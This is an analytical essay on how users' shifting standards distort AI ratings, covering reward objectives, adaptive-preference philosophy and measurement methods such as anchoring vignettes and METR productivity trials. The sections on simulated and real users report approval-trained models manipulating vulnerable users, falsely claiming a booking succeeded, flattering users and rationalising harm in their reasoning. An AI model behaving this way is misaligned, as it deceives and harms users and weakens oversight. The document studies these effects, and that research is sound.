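| Final reward | The user's baseline at the end | Yes, and it also improves the verdict on earlier replies |
| Initial reward | The user's baseline at the start | No, but the system ignores any later change of standards, even a well-founded one |
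| Natural shifts reward | The baseline the user would have had without the system | No, but nobody can observe that baseline |

Carroll and colleagues consider standard reinforcement learning from human feedback similar to the final-reward objective, because people judge a model's full output after seeing it. None of the eight objectives solves the general problem, because each either can allow influence that people may not want or is so restrictive that doing nothing is often the only acceptable policy.

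The baseline is an easier case than Bob's in one respect. Bob would want opposite things from the system before and after his conversion, whereas users with baselines of 50 and 70 both want the best possible answer every time, at least if quality is a single number. A system that maximises real-time reward might still issue needless warnings or delay an improvement. Carroll and colleagues note that real-time reward can lead a system away from the best policy even when all of a person's possible selves agree on what that policy is.

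They also prove, for a simple class of cases, that if a permanent change in the user raises the average reward, a system with a long enough horizon will cause that change. The theorem doesn't apply directly to baselines, because a lowered baseline rises again as the user adapts. If value is proportional to the gap, a warning that lowers the baseline by 10 adds 10 to the next score, then 8, then 6.4, and 50 in total. To gain more, the system would have to repeat its warnings, and users might learn to ignore them.

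Training over a longer horizon can also account for delayed harms. Carroll and colleagues use the example of clickbait, which wins clicks today but makes people trust the recommendations less. Training over months discourages clickbait because it counts the later clicks lost, which training on one click at a time ignores. Similarly, only long-horizon training would count the ratings lost when a user leaves because an assistant always sounds doubtful.

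### What models have learned from simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a model learns when it is rewarded for users' approval. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained open-weight model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. They repeated the cycle of conversation, rating and update several times, using Kahneman–Tversky Optimization to update the model.

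The model learned harmful behaviour within a few cycles. In conversations resembling therapy, it began to encourage drug use, theft or violence when the user wanted it to. On political questions, it agreed strongly with extreme views. When users were unsure about trying something harmful, it left out the risks.

At first, every simulated user rewarded such replies. The researchers then had only some of the therapy users reward harmful validation, while the others rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% rewarded harmful validation, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. The descriptions usually implied that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the model also learned to target them when the descriptions didn't. Average scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not change.

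The closest result to expectation management came from an assistant that booked flights and other reservations. Sometimes the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see it. Admitting the error usually earned a thumbs down, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if it had not yet tried, or to ask whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. That last response could reduce the user's disappointment by making them want the trip less.

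When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying but more often discouraged users from booking. This suggests that blocking false statements may push a model towards tactics that are harder to call false. But this tactic worked by changing what the user wanted, not by promising poor service and then exceeding the promise.

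Reading a model's reasoning might not reveal such tactics either. When the researchers let a trained model write out its thoughts before replying, it nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user. A needless warning would be even easier to justify because it looks like modesty.

The experiment shows what this kind of training can do, but not how often it has these effects in practice. Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward bad behaviour, and they acknowledge that some of the situations were unrealistic. They also tried training over as many as ten steps, where a system should gain more from shaping a user. The training was unstable, and harm did not increase significantly compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to their training method and expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon methods improve.

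### What has happened with real users

Later evidence came from real users of Meta's chatbot. In the version that Han and colleagues trained most strongly on predicted hearts, 2.8% of replies contained "bye", compared with 0.7% in the version trained without them. Its score on a separate measure of helpfulness was 16% lower, and its replies contained about half as many follow-up questions. People often give hearts as they leave, and the model had learned to say goodbye sooner, not to promise less.

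OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 reached far more people. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that engineers made many candidate versions. The one known internally as HH did best in tests on users, who preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that HH felt wrong because it flattered users and was too eager to keep them talking, but the company released it anyway.

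OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. On Sunday night it changed the model's hidden instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The company says the reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was one of several changes that each looked beneficial alone. It believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the users' ratings probably amplified the shift toward flattery. Its release process had no test for sycophancy.

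OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and because it made so many changes at once, it can't say how much the thumbs ratings alone contributed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer conclusion from inside the company, that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Restoring the previous version didn't fully solve the problem. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the last couple of updates too sycophantic, and those included the version the company had just restored.

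The episode supports the claim that training on approval can spread a behaviour that doesn't help users, and that tests based on approval can then miss it. But the model was raising expectations, as when it told someone who jokingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal that the idea had potential. Users rate such a reply before anyone could open the café and lose money, so the flattery fits the incentive that Liang and colleagues found when ratings come before the result.

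In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This should reduce the reward for flattery if users come to regret the advice, but it would also extend the period over which a system could be rewarded for lowering users' expectations. Han and colleagues similarly propose training on retention and trust, though they found that very long-term signals are hard to predict from individual replies. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for users' well-being, adds that companies rarely measure longer-term outcomes and that these are difficult to turn into the frequent feedback that training needs. For now, that difficulty limits both how much long-term training can discourage flattery and how much it can reward lowering expectations.

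*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) is about measuring and detecting manipulation that targets vulnerable users. Ibrahim and colleagues found that letting people choose between neutral, challenging and sycophantic assistants did not reduce their preference for the sycophantic one. Companies therefore can't rely on offering this choice alone to remove the reward for flattery.

### Could a reward model learn to prefer a rescue?

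A reward model trained on whole conversations might favour a poor start followed by a recovery. Gooding and Grefenstette (2025), in *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, analysed about 2,100 conversations between people and an AI assistant, each rated by the user for satisfaction on a five-point scale. They converted each turn into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured the distances between turns. Their method, TRACE, predicts satisfaction from these distances and the timing of the turns, without using the words themselves.

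In 68% of pairs, TRACE picked the conversation that the user had rated higher. A language model that read the full transcripts was right in 70%, and a combination of the two was right in 80%. Gooding and Grefenstette propose using TRACE as a reward for training.

Satisfaction was lowest when the first reply was close in meaning to the user's request but the conversation then became erratic, which the researchers call the "Broken Promise" effect. It was highest when the first reply was far from the request in meaning and the conversation then stayed steady. They conclude that users reward a system for recovering from an early mistake.

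A reward model could learn this pattern and give high scores to an assistant that starts badly and improves. Since TRACE doesn't use the text of the conversation, it couldn't distinguish a real recovery from a staged one. A single rating for the whole conversation makes this more likely because, as the earlier calculation shows, a weak draft lowers the baseline and no separate rating penalises it.

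However, the study doesn't show that the first replies in these conversations were bad. A reply can be far from the request in meaning because it misses the point, asks a useful question, or adds an original idea. The pattern is also only a correlation, and people with easier tasks may have had steadier conversations and been happier for that reason. When the researchers looked at the first reply on its own, users tolerated a small distance but became less satisfied beyond a certain point, so starting badly would still risk lowering satisfaction. The researchers tested TRACE only on recorded conversations and did not train an assistant with it.

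A model might manage expectations more skilfully if it could predict them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations*, tested how well six models could do so. They used people's follow-up messages in real ChatGPT conversations to identify expectations that the first answer had not met. Each model then tried to predict these expectations from the opening request alone. Users expressed 2.9 expectations per conversation on average, and the best model covered only about 40% of them, even with ten guesses.

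This is weak reassurance. The models tested were GPT-4o, from 2024, and five small open-weight models, so current systems may do much better. The test also left out expectations that the original answer had met, which may have been easier to guess. And Li and colleagues use "expectation" to mean what a user wants an answer to contain, such as practical steps or a certain format, not how good the user thinks it will be. A model that can't guess someone's preferred format may still learn, by trial and error in training, that saying "this is a difficult one" raises ratings.

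### What works against it

In the published experiments, training on approval has taught models to flatter, lie, exaggerate and end conversations early. No experiment appears to have taught a model to lower users' expectations of its performance and then exceed them. This may be because nobody has looked carefully, but there are also reasons why the behaviour might be rare.

Much of the training for chatbots uses side-by-side comparisons, where the reader's baseline applies to both answers and so cancels out. A disclaimer could still lower expectations for one answer alone, but the reader can compare that answer with the other on the same screen. If the two are equally good, many readers would presumably prefer the one without the disclaimer.

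Competition for new users is another reason not to lower expectations, since a modest description can put people off trying an assistant. Companies also care about how often people return. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. An assistant that keeps stressing its limits is unlikely to help meet such a goal. This pressure is weaker when users can't easily leave, as with software their employer has chosen.

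Honesty training should also help, especially against overstated difficulty and padded estimates, which are false statements that a developer can check. Its effects can also carry over to other tasks. Liang and colleagues trained their hindsight assistant only on shopping, yet it did better than the original model on general tests of truthfulness. But honesty training may not prevent generic disclaimers such as "I may make mistakes", which are always true, or weak first drafts, which make no claim. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, adding safety examples to the training data improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data.

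Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of an assistant on the same tasks, with people rating one copy's work before they know the result and the other's afterwards. Before each task, each copy would give an estimate of how long it will take and how likely it is to succeed. If the argument about timing is right, the first copy's estimates should become more optimistic than its record justifies, and the second's more pessimistic. Simulated users would make the experiment cheaper, but researchers would have to decide how strongly those users respond to their expectations, which is one of the things the experiment is meant to measure.

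## Should rising standards be corrected for or respected?

When users become harder to please, developers can correct for the change by adjusting today's ratings to the standard people used to apply, or respect it by taking today's ratings as the best evidence of how good the product is. The right choice depends on why people's ratings changed.

### Four reasons for a changed verdict

A person can judge the same cover letter differently at different times for at least four reasons, listed in the table. The first three could explain why the applicant turned against the letter. The last makes a judgment more favourable.

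| Why the verdict changed | What happened to the applicant | Better guide to benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Needs grew or better options appeared | Employers expect more, or a newer model writes better letters | The later verdict for decisions now, though the earlier one was right in its time |
| The user learned to spot flaws | The applicant notices a missing detail that was always missing | The later verdict, even about the past |
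| The user got used to the product | The letter saves as much work as before but no longer impresses | Usually the earlier verdict |
| The system talked the user into expecting less | After hearing that such letters are very hard to write, the applicant approves of a weak one | The earlier verdict |

When better options appear, whether a low rating is correct also depends on what question the user is answering. Suppose the applicant needs three hours to write a letter alone, 30 minutes with the old model and 20 minutes with a new one. The old model still saves two and a half hours, but it takes ten minutes longer than the new one. A thumbs down for the old model is correct if it means "I should use something else" but wrong if it means "this doesn't help."

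Chen and colleagues, who found the drift on Chatbot Arena, write that "not all drift should be removed". They argue that if users' needs have really risen, a measure of current satisfaction should reflect that, so they advise platforms to report such a measure alongside one with a fixed standard. They also say that training labels that follow users' changing standards help teach a model what people want now, but add noise if the aim is a fixed level of quality.

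When users learn to spot flaws, their later verdict is also the better guide to the quality of earlier output, because the detail about the applicant's last job was already missing from the letter in 2023. But users who find more flaws don't always judge better. If employers don't mind stock phrases, an applicant who has learned to hate them may reject a letter that would have led to an interview.

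Getting used to a tool doesn't reduce the time it saves, so users' earlier judgment of it is closer to the truth, although excitement about something new may have made that judgment too generous. Products used for pleasure are different. Someone who no longer enjoys talking to a companion chatbot has lost part of what it was for, and their later judgment reflects that.

When a system's warning has lowered the user's expectations, the user's earlier verdict is the better guide only if the warning was misleading, because an accurate warning makes the later verdict better informed.

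Several of these causes can affect the same person, so correcting for all of the drift would remove the effect of what users have learned along with the effect of what they have merely got used to.

### Contentment with little

Philosophers have worried more about people who have learned to want too little than about people who want too much. Jon Elster discusses people who have learned to want too little in an essay on sour grapes in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), edited by Amartya Sen and Bernard Williams. In the fable, a fox decides that some grapes are sour only because he can't reach them. Elster calls such preferences adaptive. If welfare consists of getting what one wants, as many utilitarians believe, then keeping the grapes from the fox does no harm. Elster asks why satisfying people's wants should be the test of a good policy if those wants depend on what people could get.

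In his version of the fable, which Elster quotes in *Sour Grapes* (online edition, 2016), La Fontaine asks whether the fox did better not to complain. He may have, since he couldn't reach the grapes anyway. But his contentment doesn't justify putting the grapes out of reach. Some of the smartphone users who stopped asking their assistant hard questions may have been in a similar position. If they had come to think that such questions weren't worth asking, their satisfaction would be weak evidence that the assistant was good enough.

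Elster distinguishes learning from adaptation partly by whether the change in preference reverses. A farm worker who moves to the city may come to prefer it. If he has learned what city life offers, he should still prefer it after returning to the farm, but if he has only resigned himself to it, his old preference should come back. The test isn't conclusive, because addiction can also be hard to reverse. By the same test, a chatbot user who has learned to spot invented facts should still spot them after months with a weaker model, while one who had merely got used to a better model should become easier to please again.

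Elster separates manipulation from cases where people adjust their own preferences, because someone else deliberately causes the change. He condemns it for violating people's autonomy, whatever it does to their satisfaction. That supports relying on users' earlier verdict when a system has misled them into expecting less.

In their introduction to the collection, Sen and Williams go further and argue that something can be valuable even if nobody wants it. People under an oppressive regime may lack the courage to want freedom, or the experience that would make them want it.

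In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy, and that policy should protect a list of central capabilities, the things people need to be able to do and be. She describes women who put up with poor conditions until they took part in a consciousness-raising programme. They then became much more discontented and asked the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. The programme would have looked like a failure in a satisfaction survey. Critics reply that the women had always preferred better conditions and only lacked information about their options. On either view, their earlier contentment was a poor guide to how well off they were.

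In Elster's main example, which uses invented numbers, people's total satisfaction falls from 10 before the Industrial Revolution to 8 after it, because their wants grow faster than their incomes. By their new standards, the old way of life would be worth only 5, so they wouldn't go back. Someone who only adds up satisfaction would have to call industrialisation a mistake. Someone who looks only at preferences would get no answer, because people preferred the old life before the change and the new one after it. Elster thinks greater frustration can be worth accepting if people's wants are no longer limited to what they expect to get.

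He doesn't conclude that newer wants are always better. Beyond some point, he writes, the pursuit of more goods becomes an addiction. He also describes a person whose craving for novelty leads to ruin through a series of changes that each seem like an improvement. His figures, multiplied by four, can describe a series of AI models:

| Model | Warmth | Accuracy | What users of the previous model notice |
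|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 6 | – |
| Second | 3 | 2 | It is warmer |
| Third | 1 | 3 | It is more accurate |
| Fourth | 1.5 | 1 | It is warmer |

If users care most about whatever their current model does worst, they welcome every replacement, even though the fourth model is worse than the first in both respects. A company that always followed its users' latest verdict could end up with a worse model this way, so respecting current standards isn't automatically safe.

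### What people choose, feel and remember

Elster's argument concerns where wants come from. Another question is whether getting what they choose makes people better off, even by their own feelings. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes two meanings of utility. Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices. Experienced utility is how pleasant or painful the outcome is to live through, which is what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham meant by utility.

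They illustrate the difference with a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him a shock. He forgets the shock each time, so the next morning he is as likely to choose that toaster as the other. The two toasters have equal decision utility for him but very different experienced utility.

People with normal memories can make a similar mistake. In one trial of an experiment, 32 people held a hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In another, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When they had to choose which trial to repeat, 69% chose the longer one, even though it included all the pain of the shorter one and more.

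Kahneman and colleagues' explanation is that people remembering an episode give most weight to its worst moment and its end, and very little to its length. Among people who felt a clear improvement in the longer trial, pain averaged 8.5 on a 14-point scale after 60 seconds and 4.4 after 90. If 8.5 was also the worst moment, the average of the worst and last moments is 8.5 for the short trial and 6.45 for the long one. The researchers instead propose measuring the whole experience by adding up the pain at each moment, which makes the longer trial worse.

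The same thing happened in a hospital. Doctors examined the bowels of 682 patients, and for a random half they left the instrument in place for about an extra minute, which was uncomfortable but often less painful than what came before. Those patients remembered the procedure more favourably. The researchers wanted to make patients more willing to have the examination again if they needed it, so the extra discomfort might have benefited some patients' health. Still, the better rating didn't mean they had suffered less.

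A rating at the end of a chatbot conversation is also a judgment from memory, so even one person's sincere verdict may misrepresent how the conversation felt. Feelings may also be the wrong measure. If only pleasure mattered, a system would benefit users slightly by lowering their expectations and then pleasantly surprising them. That seems wrong for a cover letter, because the applicant wants an interview more than a pleasant surprise. Kahneman and colleagues limit their analysis to outcomes for which a separate value judgment has made experience a relevant standard, and they say this isn't true of every outcome.

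### People who adapt but still care

Adaptation makes it especially risky to judge benefit by feelings. *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* (Loewenstein and Ubel, 2008) considers what would happen if governments based policy only on people's experienced happiness. In one of Loewenstein and Ubel's studies, kidney dialysis patients and healthy people carried handheld computers that asked about their mood at random times for a week. The two groups' moods differed only slightly. A government that looked only at mood would therefore see little reason to prevent kidney failure.

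Patients themselves care a great deal about their health. The researchers asked people with a colostomy, a surgical opening in the abdomen through which waste leaves the body, to imagine they had ten years to live. Although these patients' moods were similar to other people's, the median patient would give up 18 months of that time to live the rest without the colostomy.

Patients might overestimate how much happier they would be without the condition, in which case 18 months would be too much to give up. Loewenstein and Ubel tested a related possibility. They had some people reflect on how their feelings about past events had faded, then asked everyone to imagine living with a disability. The exercise made people expect a better life with a disability, but it didn't significantly change how much they would sacrifice to avoid one. So their aversion didn't come only from forgetting that they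 would adapt, though this doesn't show that the patients' own estimates were right.

One explanation is that people value what they can do, not just how they feel. Another is that they value understanding. A wine expert may enjoy an ordinary glass less than a beginner does, but Loewenstein and Ubel suspect that most experts wouldn't give up their knowledge to get that enjoyment back. The applicant who has learned to see a letter's flaws may feel the same way. Someone who no longer takes any pleasure in a chatbot's help might still give up a lot to keep it, in which case their loss of pleasure would be a poor measure of how much they benefit.

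Choices have problems too. In another study, people compared two operations for colon cancer. Both cured 80% of patients without complications. With the first, the other 20% died. With the second, 16% died and 4% survived with one of four complications, such as a wound infection that took a year to heal. More than 90% of participants said they would rather have each of these complications than die, yet most chose the first operation.

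Loewenstein and Ubel conclude that neither choices nor feelings are enough on their own. They want people to decide for themselves, with good information about how each outcome is likely to feel, but without having to base the decision on feelings. For decisions that affect everyone, they suggest gathering a random sample of citizens to hear from experts and discuss the options. On this approach, a company that doubts its users' verdicts should first give them better information.

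### The objection from paternalism

Critics can object that a company should not tell adults they are wrong about what satisfies them. A user who rejects an AI-written letter has said what they think of it. It is paternalistic, they can argue, to count that rejection as approval because the same letter would have pleased people in 2023.

The company's own evaluators have baselines too. Engineers who use the strongest unreleased models every day may be harder to please than any customer. Recruiting new raters doesn't provide a neutral standard, because later arrivals on Chatbot Arena were harsher even on their first recorded vote. The 2023 standard isn't neutral either, since many of the people who applied it had hardly used a chatbot. Carroll and colleagues compared training objectives and found no general way to decide which of a person's changing preferences should count.

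Loewenstein and Ubel accept part of this objection. They acknowledge that trying to correct people's mistakes always involves value judgments, and that researchers tried to change people's minds about the two operations because they were convinced the popular choice was wrong.

The objection applies less to measuring satisfaction than to acting on the measurements. A company that reports both the raw rating and one adjusted to an earlier standard doesn't override anyone. If it trains a model on the adjusted ratings, or keeps offering an old version because people once liked it, it changes what users get despite what they now say they want.

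The reason the verdict changed also matters. If the applicant's needs have grown, the objection succeeds, because the applicant knows more than the company about the jobs they are applying for. It also succeeds if the applicant has learned to spot flaws, since a correction would replace an informed judgment with a less informed one. The applicant may still be wrong about which flaws matter to employers, but the company can help by showing which kinds of letter lead to interviews, without correcting the rating.

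The objection is weaker if the applicant has merely got used to the letter. A thumbs down may then mean only that the letter was disappointing, so a company wouldn't contradict the applicant by concluding that the letter still saves an evening's work. But that wouldn't entitle the company to stop the applicant from switching to another product.

The objection is weakest when the system has misled the applicant into expecting less. Discounting the resulting approval then brings the measure closer to what the applicant would have said if the system hadn't interfered with their judgment. Evaluators must still decide whether a warning was misleading, but they can check it against the system's record without judging the applicant's taste.

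The company's interests are a further reason for caution. It will be tempted to correct for users who have become harsher, because that raises its scores, but not for users whom its system has persuaded to expect less, because that would lower them. Fornell has complained that companies use rising expectations as an excuse for falling satisfaction. A company that adjusts its scores upward should therefore have to show that its users have merely got used to the product, and haven't found real faults or developed new needs.

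## How can benefit be measured when users' standards move?

To correct ratings for rising standards, a company has to know how far the standards have risen. It can estimate this by having people rate the same thing at different times. It can also rely less on ratings and measure what users achieve with the system.

### Frozen models as a yardstick

If voters on Chatbot Arena became harsher towards AI in general, their verdicts on some frozen models should show how much to correct their verdicts on others. Chen and colleagues tested this on the 18 frozen models with at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. For each model, they

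1. set aside every pair that included the model;
2. used the remaining frozen pairs to estimate how much the share of "both are bad" votes had risen by each month, comparing every pair only with itself;
3. subtracted that rise from the verdicts on the model's own pairs in the same month; and
4. measured the trend that was left.

Suppose the rejection rate for one model's pairs rises from 12% in January to 20% in June, while the rate for the other pairs rises by 7 points. Subtracting those 7 points gives a corrected June rate of 13%, so only one point of the increase is specific to that model.

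Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models showed a significant rise in rejections, and the average trend was 1.40 points a month. After it, the average was 0.19 points a month, with three models still showing a significant rise and one a significant fall. The correction therefore removed most of the drift from each model's scores, even though that model's own pairs weren't used to estimate the drift.

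The correction removes anything that affects all models alike, including harder prompts, so its success isn't evidence that voters' standards caused the drift. That matters little to a company that only wants to know whether its own model has got worse. The method also subtracts the same number of points from every model. This was reasonable on the Arena, where rejections rose about as fast for the weakest third of pairs (1.63 points a month) as for the strongest third (1.75). Over a long enough period the method would fail, because a model that people already reject nearly every time can't be rejected much more often. A platform would have to add newer frozen models before the old ones reached that point.

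A company could apply the same idea to thumbs-up ratings. Suppose 80% of its assistant's ratings were positive last year, and 80% are positive this year, after an upgrade. The company still gives last year's version to a small random share of users, and only 72% of their ratings are now positive. By this year's standard, the upgrade raises the positive share by 8 percentage points. This method gives some users worse answers than they could have had.

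### Saved answers and separate questions

A frozen model still receives new prompts, and its answers may get worse if people ask harder questions. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest a stricter benchmark, a set of saved prompts with saved answers. Because these stay fixed, any change in judgments must come from the people judging or from how the platform presents the answers.

Saved answers also have weaknesses. An answer about current events goes out of date. People who rate the same answer again may remember their earlier rating. The raters didn't write the prompt, so they may be worse than the original user at judging whether the answer would have helped.

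The Arena's buttons also lose information. A voter who clicks "both are bad" doesn't say which answer was better, and one who picks a winner doesn't say whether the loser was acceptable. Chen and colleagues recommend requiring every voter to choose the better answer and to judge separately whether each is good enough. The table shows how a voter would respond to two cover letters, A with a quality of 65 and B with a quality of 60.

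| Voter's threshold | Vote on the Arena | Forced choice | Good enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | A | A | Both |
| 62 | A | A | Only A |
| 70 | Both are bad | A | Neither |

The Arena vote is the same at thresholds of 50 and 62, so it doesn't detect the first part of the rise. At 70, the vote no longer shows that A is better. The two questions measure both the stable ranking and the rising threshold.

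### Anchoring vignettes

Survey researchers have a similar problem when they compare people who use a scale differently. Two people in equally good health may describe it differently because one expects more. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) proposed correcting for this with anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary people. Respondents rate these people on the same scale they use for themselves. Since everyone reads the same descriptions, King and colleagues treat differences in these ratings as differences in how people use the scale.

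Bauhoff's *Anchoring Vignettes (II)* gives an example from health research. Respondents rate their own difficulty in moving around, from none to extreme. They then rate the same difficulty for people such as Paul, an athlete who runs 20 km twice a week and plays soccer with no problems.

Saved AI answers could serve as vignettes. Suppose the job applicant rates the same three saved letters each year, along with a new letter from an assistant's current version. The ratings here are invented.

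| Letter | Rating in 2023 (out of 10) | Rating in 2024 (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Saved letter, weak | 3 | 2 |
| Saved letter, ordinary | 6 | 4 |
| Saved letter, excellent | 9 | 7 |
| Assistant's new letter | 6 | 5 |

The assistant improved between 2023 and 2024, but its rating fell from 6 to 5 because the applicant became a harsher judge. The simplest correction replaces the rating with its position among the vignettes. Three vignettes allow seven positions, from below the weak letter (1) to above the excellent one (7). The assistant's letter ties with the ordinary letter in 2023 (position 4) and ranks between the ordinary and excellent letters in 2024 (position 5).

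The correction works only if the applicant uses one scale for all the letters and the saved letters seem as good to them in 2024 as in 2023. The second condition fails if the applicant has learned to spot stock phrases, because the saved letters will then seem worse too. The correction also doesn't measure whether an "excellent" letter gets anyone an interview.

### The then-test

Health researchers use the then-test to estimate how far a patient's standards have shifted. Patients rate their health before treatment. After treatment, they rate their current health and, looking back, their health before treatment. The two later ratings should reflect the same standard, so the difference between them estimates the real change in health. The difference between the original and retrospective ratings of health before treatment estimates the shift in the standard.

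Suppose the applicant rates a letter 8 in 2023 and a different letter 7 in 2024, then re-rates the first letter as 4. Comparing the original ratings shows a fall of 1 point. The then-test instead compares the second letter's 7 with the first letter's revised 4, which shows a gain of 3 points. It also shows that the applicant's rating of the first letter dropped by 4 points.

The main weakness of the then-test is that it relies on memory. Patients may not remember how they felt, and those who believe a treatment worked may exaggerate how ill they were before it. Researchers studying AI can avoid this problem because a system's output, such as a letter, can be saved. The applicant can reread the old letter, preferably without seeing its date or the name of the model. But the then-test measures change by today's standard, and doesn't show that today's standard is better than the old one.

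### Rating scales with clearer labels

A platform can also change what each rating means. Garg and Johari (2018), in *Designing Informative Rating Systems*, analysed a 90-day test on the online labour market where Filippas and colleagues had documented rating inflation. The site added a private question to its feedback form and randomly gave each client one of six versions. One version asked for a rating from 0 to 5, and another asked the same question but offered words, from "Terrible" to "Best possible freelancer!" Others asked clients to compare the freelancer with previous hires or with their expectations.

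On the numeric scale, 80.6% of ratings were the highest possible, compared with at most 35.8% on each of the verbal scales. The verbal ratings were also more informative. Clients who called someone the best freelancer they had hired were 1.56 times as likely as the average client to hire that person again during the test, compared with 1.18 times for clients who gave the highest number.

The verbal ratings did not visibly inflate over the 90 days, whereas average ratings rose by about 0.3 stars within three months when the site introduced a numeric scale in 2007. But among clients who gave at least ten ratings during the test, scores rose slowly, perhaps by a full point after 100 ratings. Clearer labels may therefore only delay inflation.

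These labels would not stop a baseline from rising with better AI. "Best freelancer I've hired" explicitly compares the freelancer with past ones, and "best chatbot I've used" would become harder to earn with every new model. Labels tied to a fixed fact, such as "I sent the letter without changing it" or "I spent more than ten minutes correcting it", should drift less, though Garg and Johari did not test such labels. People who learn to notice more flaws would still correct more of them, but the company would at least know what had changed.

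On a scale from 0 to 5, clients' average answer was 3.34 when the question was about their expectations and 4.59 on the numeric scale. The gap has no clear meaning because the scales use different words. But a company that regularly asked both questions could also see whether its product was exceeding expectations less often while users still found it useful.

### Measuring time instead of opinion

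All these methods still depend on someone's judgment, which outside records can sometimes replace. The FAQ *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009) gives two examples, checking reported voting against public records and reported health against medical tests. For an AI system, records could show whether an applicant got an interview or how long a job took.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial that measured how long developers worked on tasks with and without AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The 16 developers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for five years on average. They predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task, and they recorded how long they worked.

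The developers predicted that AI would cut the time their tasks took by 24%, and after the study they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI.

The times participants predicted for tasks with AI had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would be long. They were wrong about the effect of AI, which is harder to see because nobody did the same task both with and without it. To judge whether AI had helped, they had to compare the time a task took with their guess of how long it would have taken without AI.

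Becker and colleagues asked developers about time saved, not satisfaction, and some developers said that working with AI took less effort. They could reasonably have liked a tool that made their work slower but easier. The trial shows that people can misjudge how much time AI saves them, even after many hours of use. It doesn't show that a rising baseline caused the error, since that would tend to make developers judge AI too harshly, and they judged it too favourably.

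The size of the slowdown is also uncertain, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis that allows for differences between repeated trials, estimates the probability of a slowdown at 66–79%. The developers knew their large, mature projects very well, so AI had less to add. They also used tools from early 2025, and AI has improved greatly since.

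### When people won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the results now suggested that AI sped developers up. Tasks took developers from the first trial 18% less time with AI (margin of error from 38% less to 9% more), and took new recruits 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

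METR considers these estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without it. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot when "I was more used to taking an Uber". METR attributes the reluctance mainly to higher expectations of AI, though it had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

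A moving baseline can distort even a measure that doesn't use ratings. Once people are used to a tool, those who value it most avoid the group that has to work without it, so the trial loses the cases where the tool probably helps most. TFD (2026) found some support for this in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. Tasks took an estimated 6% less time with AI overall, but 12% less when the developer had predicted that AI would shorten them substantially. METR also thinks its own estimates of the time saved are probably too low.

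One solution is to compare two AI systems, so that nobody has to work without one. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to make the same model-training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which makes them about 1.8 times as fast. Because everyone had the same task, participants couldn't hold back tasks that suited AI best. But the pilot covered only one task, and it measured the advantage of one model over another, not over working without AI.

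Time saved can also overstate benefit. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI increased the speed and the value of their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed, but between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the question's wording. One likely reason is that AI leads people to do things that were previously not worth the trouble. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though it adds little to the project.

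These answers are also opinions, and METR gives reasons to think they are too high. Its own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR could check the public work of two of the seven people who reported the largest gains, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

### Approval and regret

Some harms become apparent only after a conversation, if at all. Anthropic's study *Who's in Charge?*, which found that users gave high ratings to conversations with disempowerment potential, also looked for signs that harm had occurred. The researchers used AI classifiers to sort more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumb up or down between late 2024 and late 2025.

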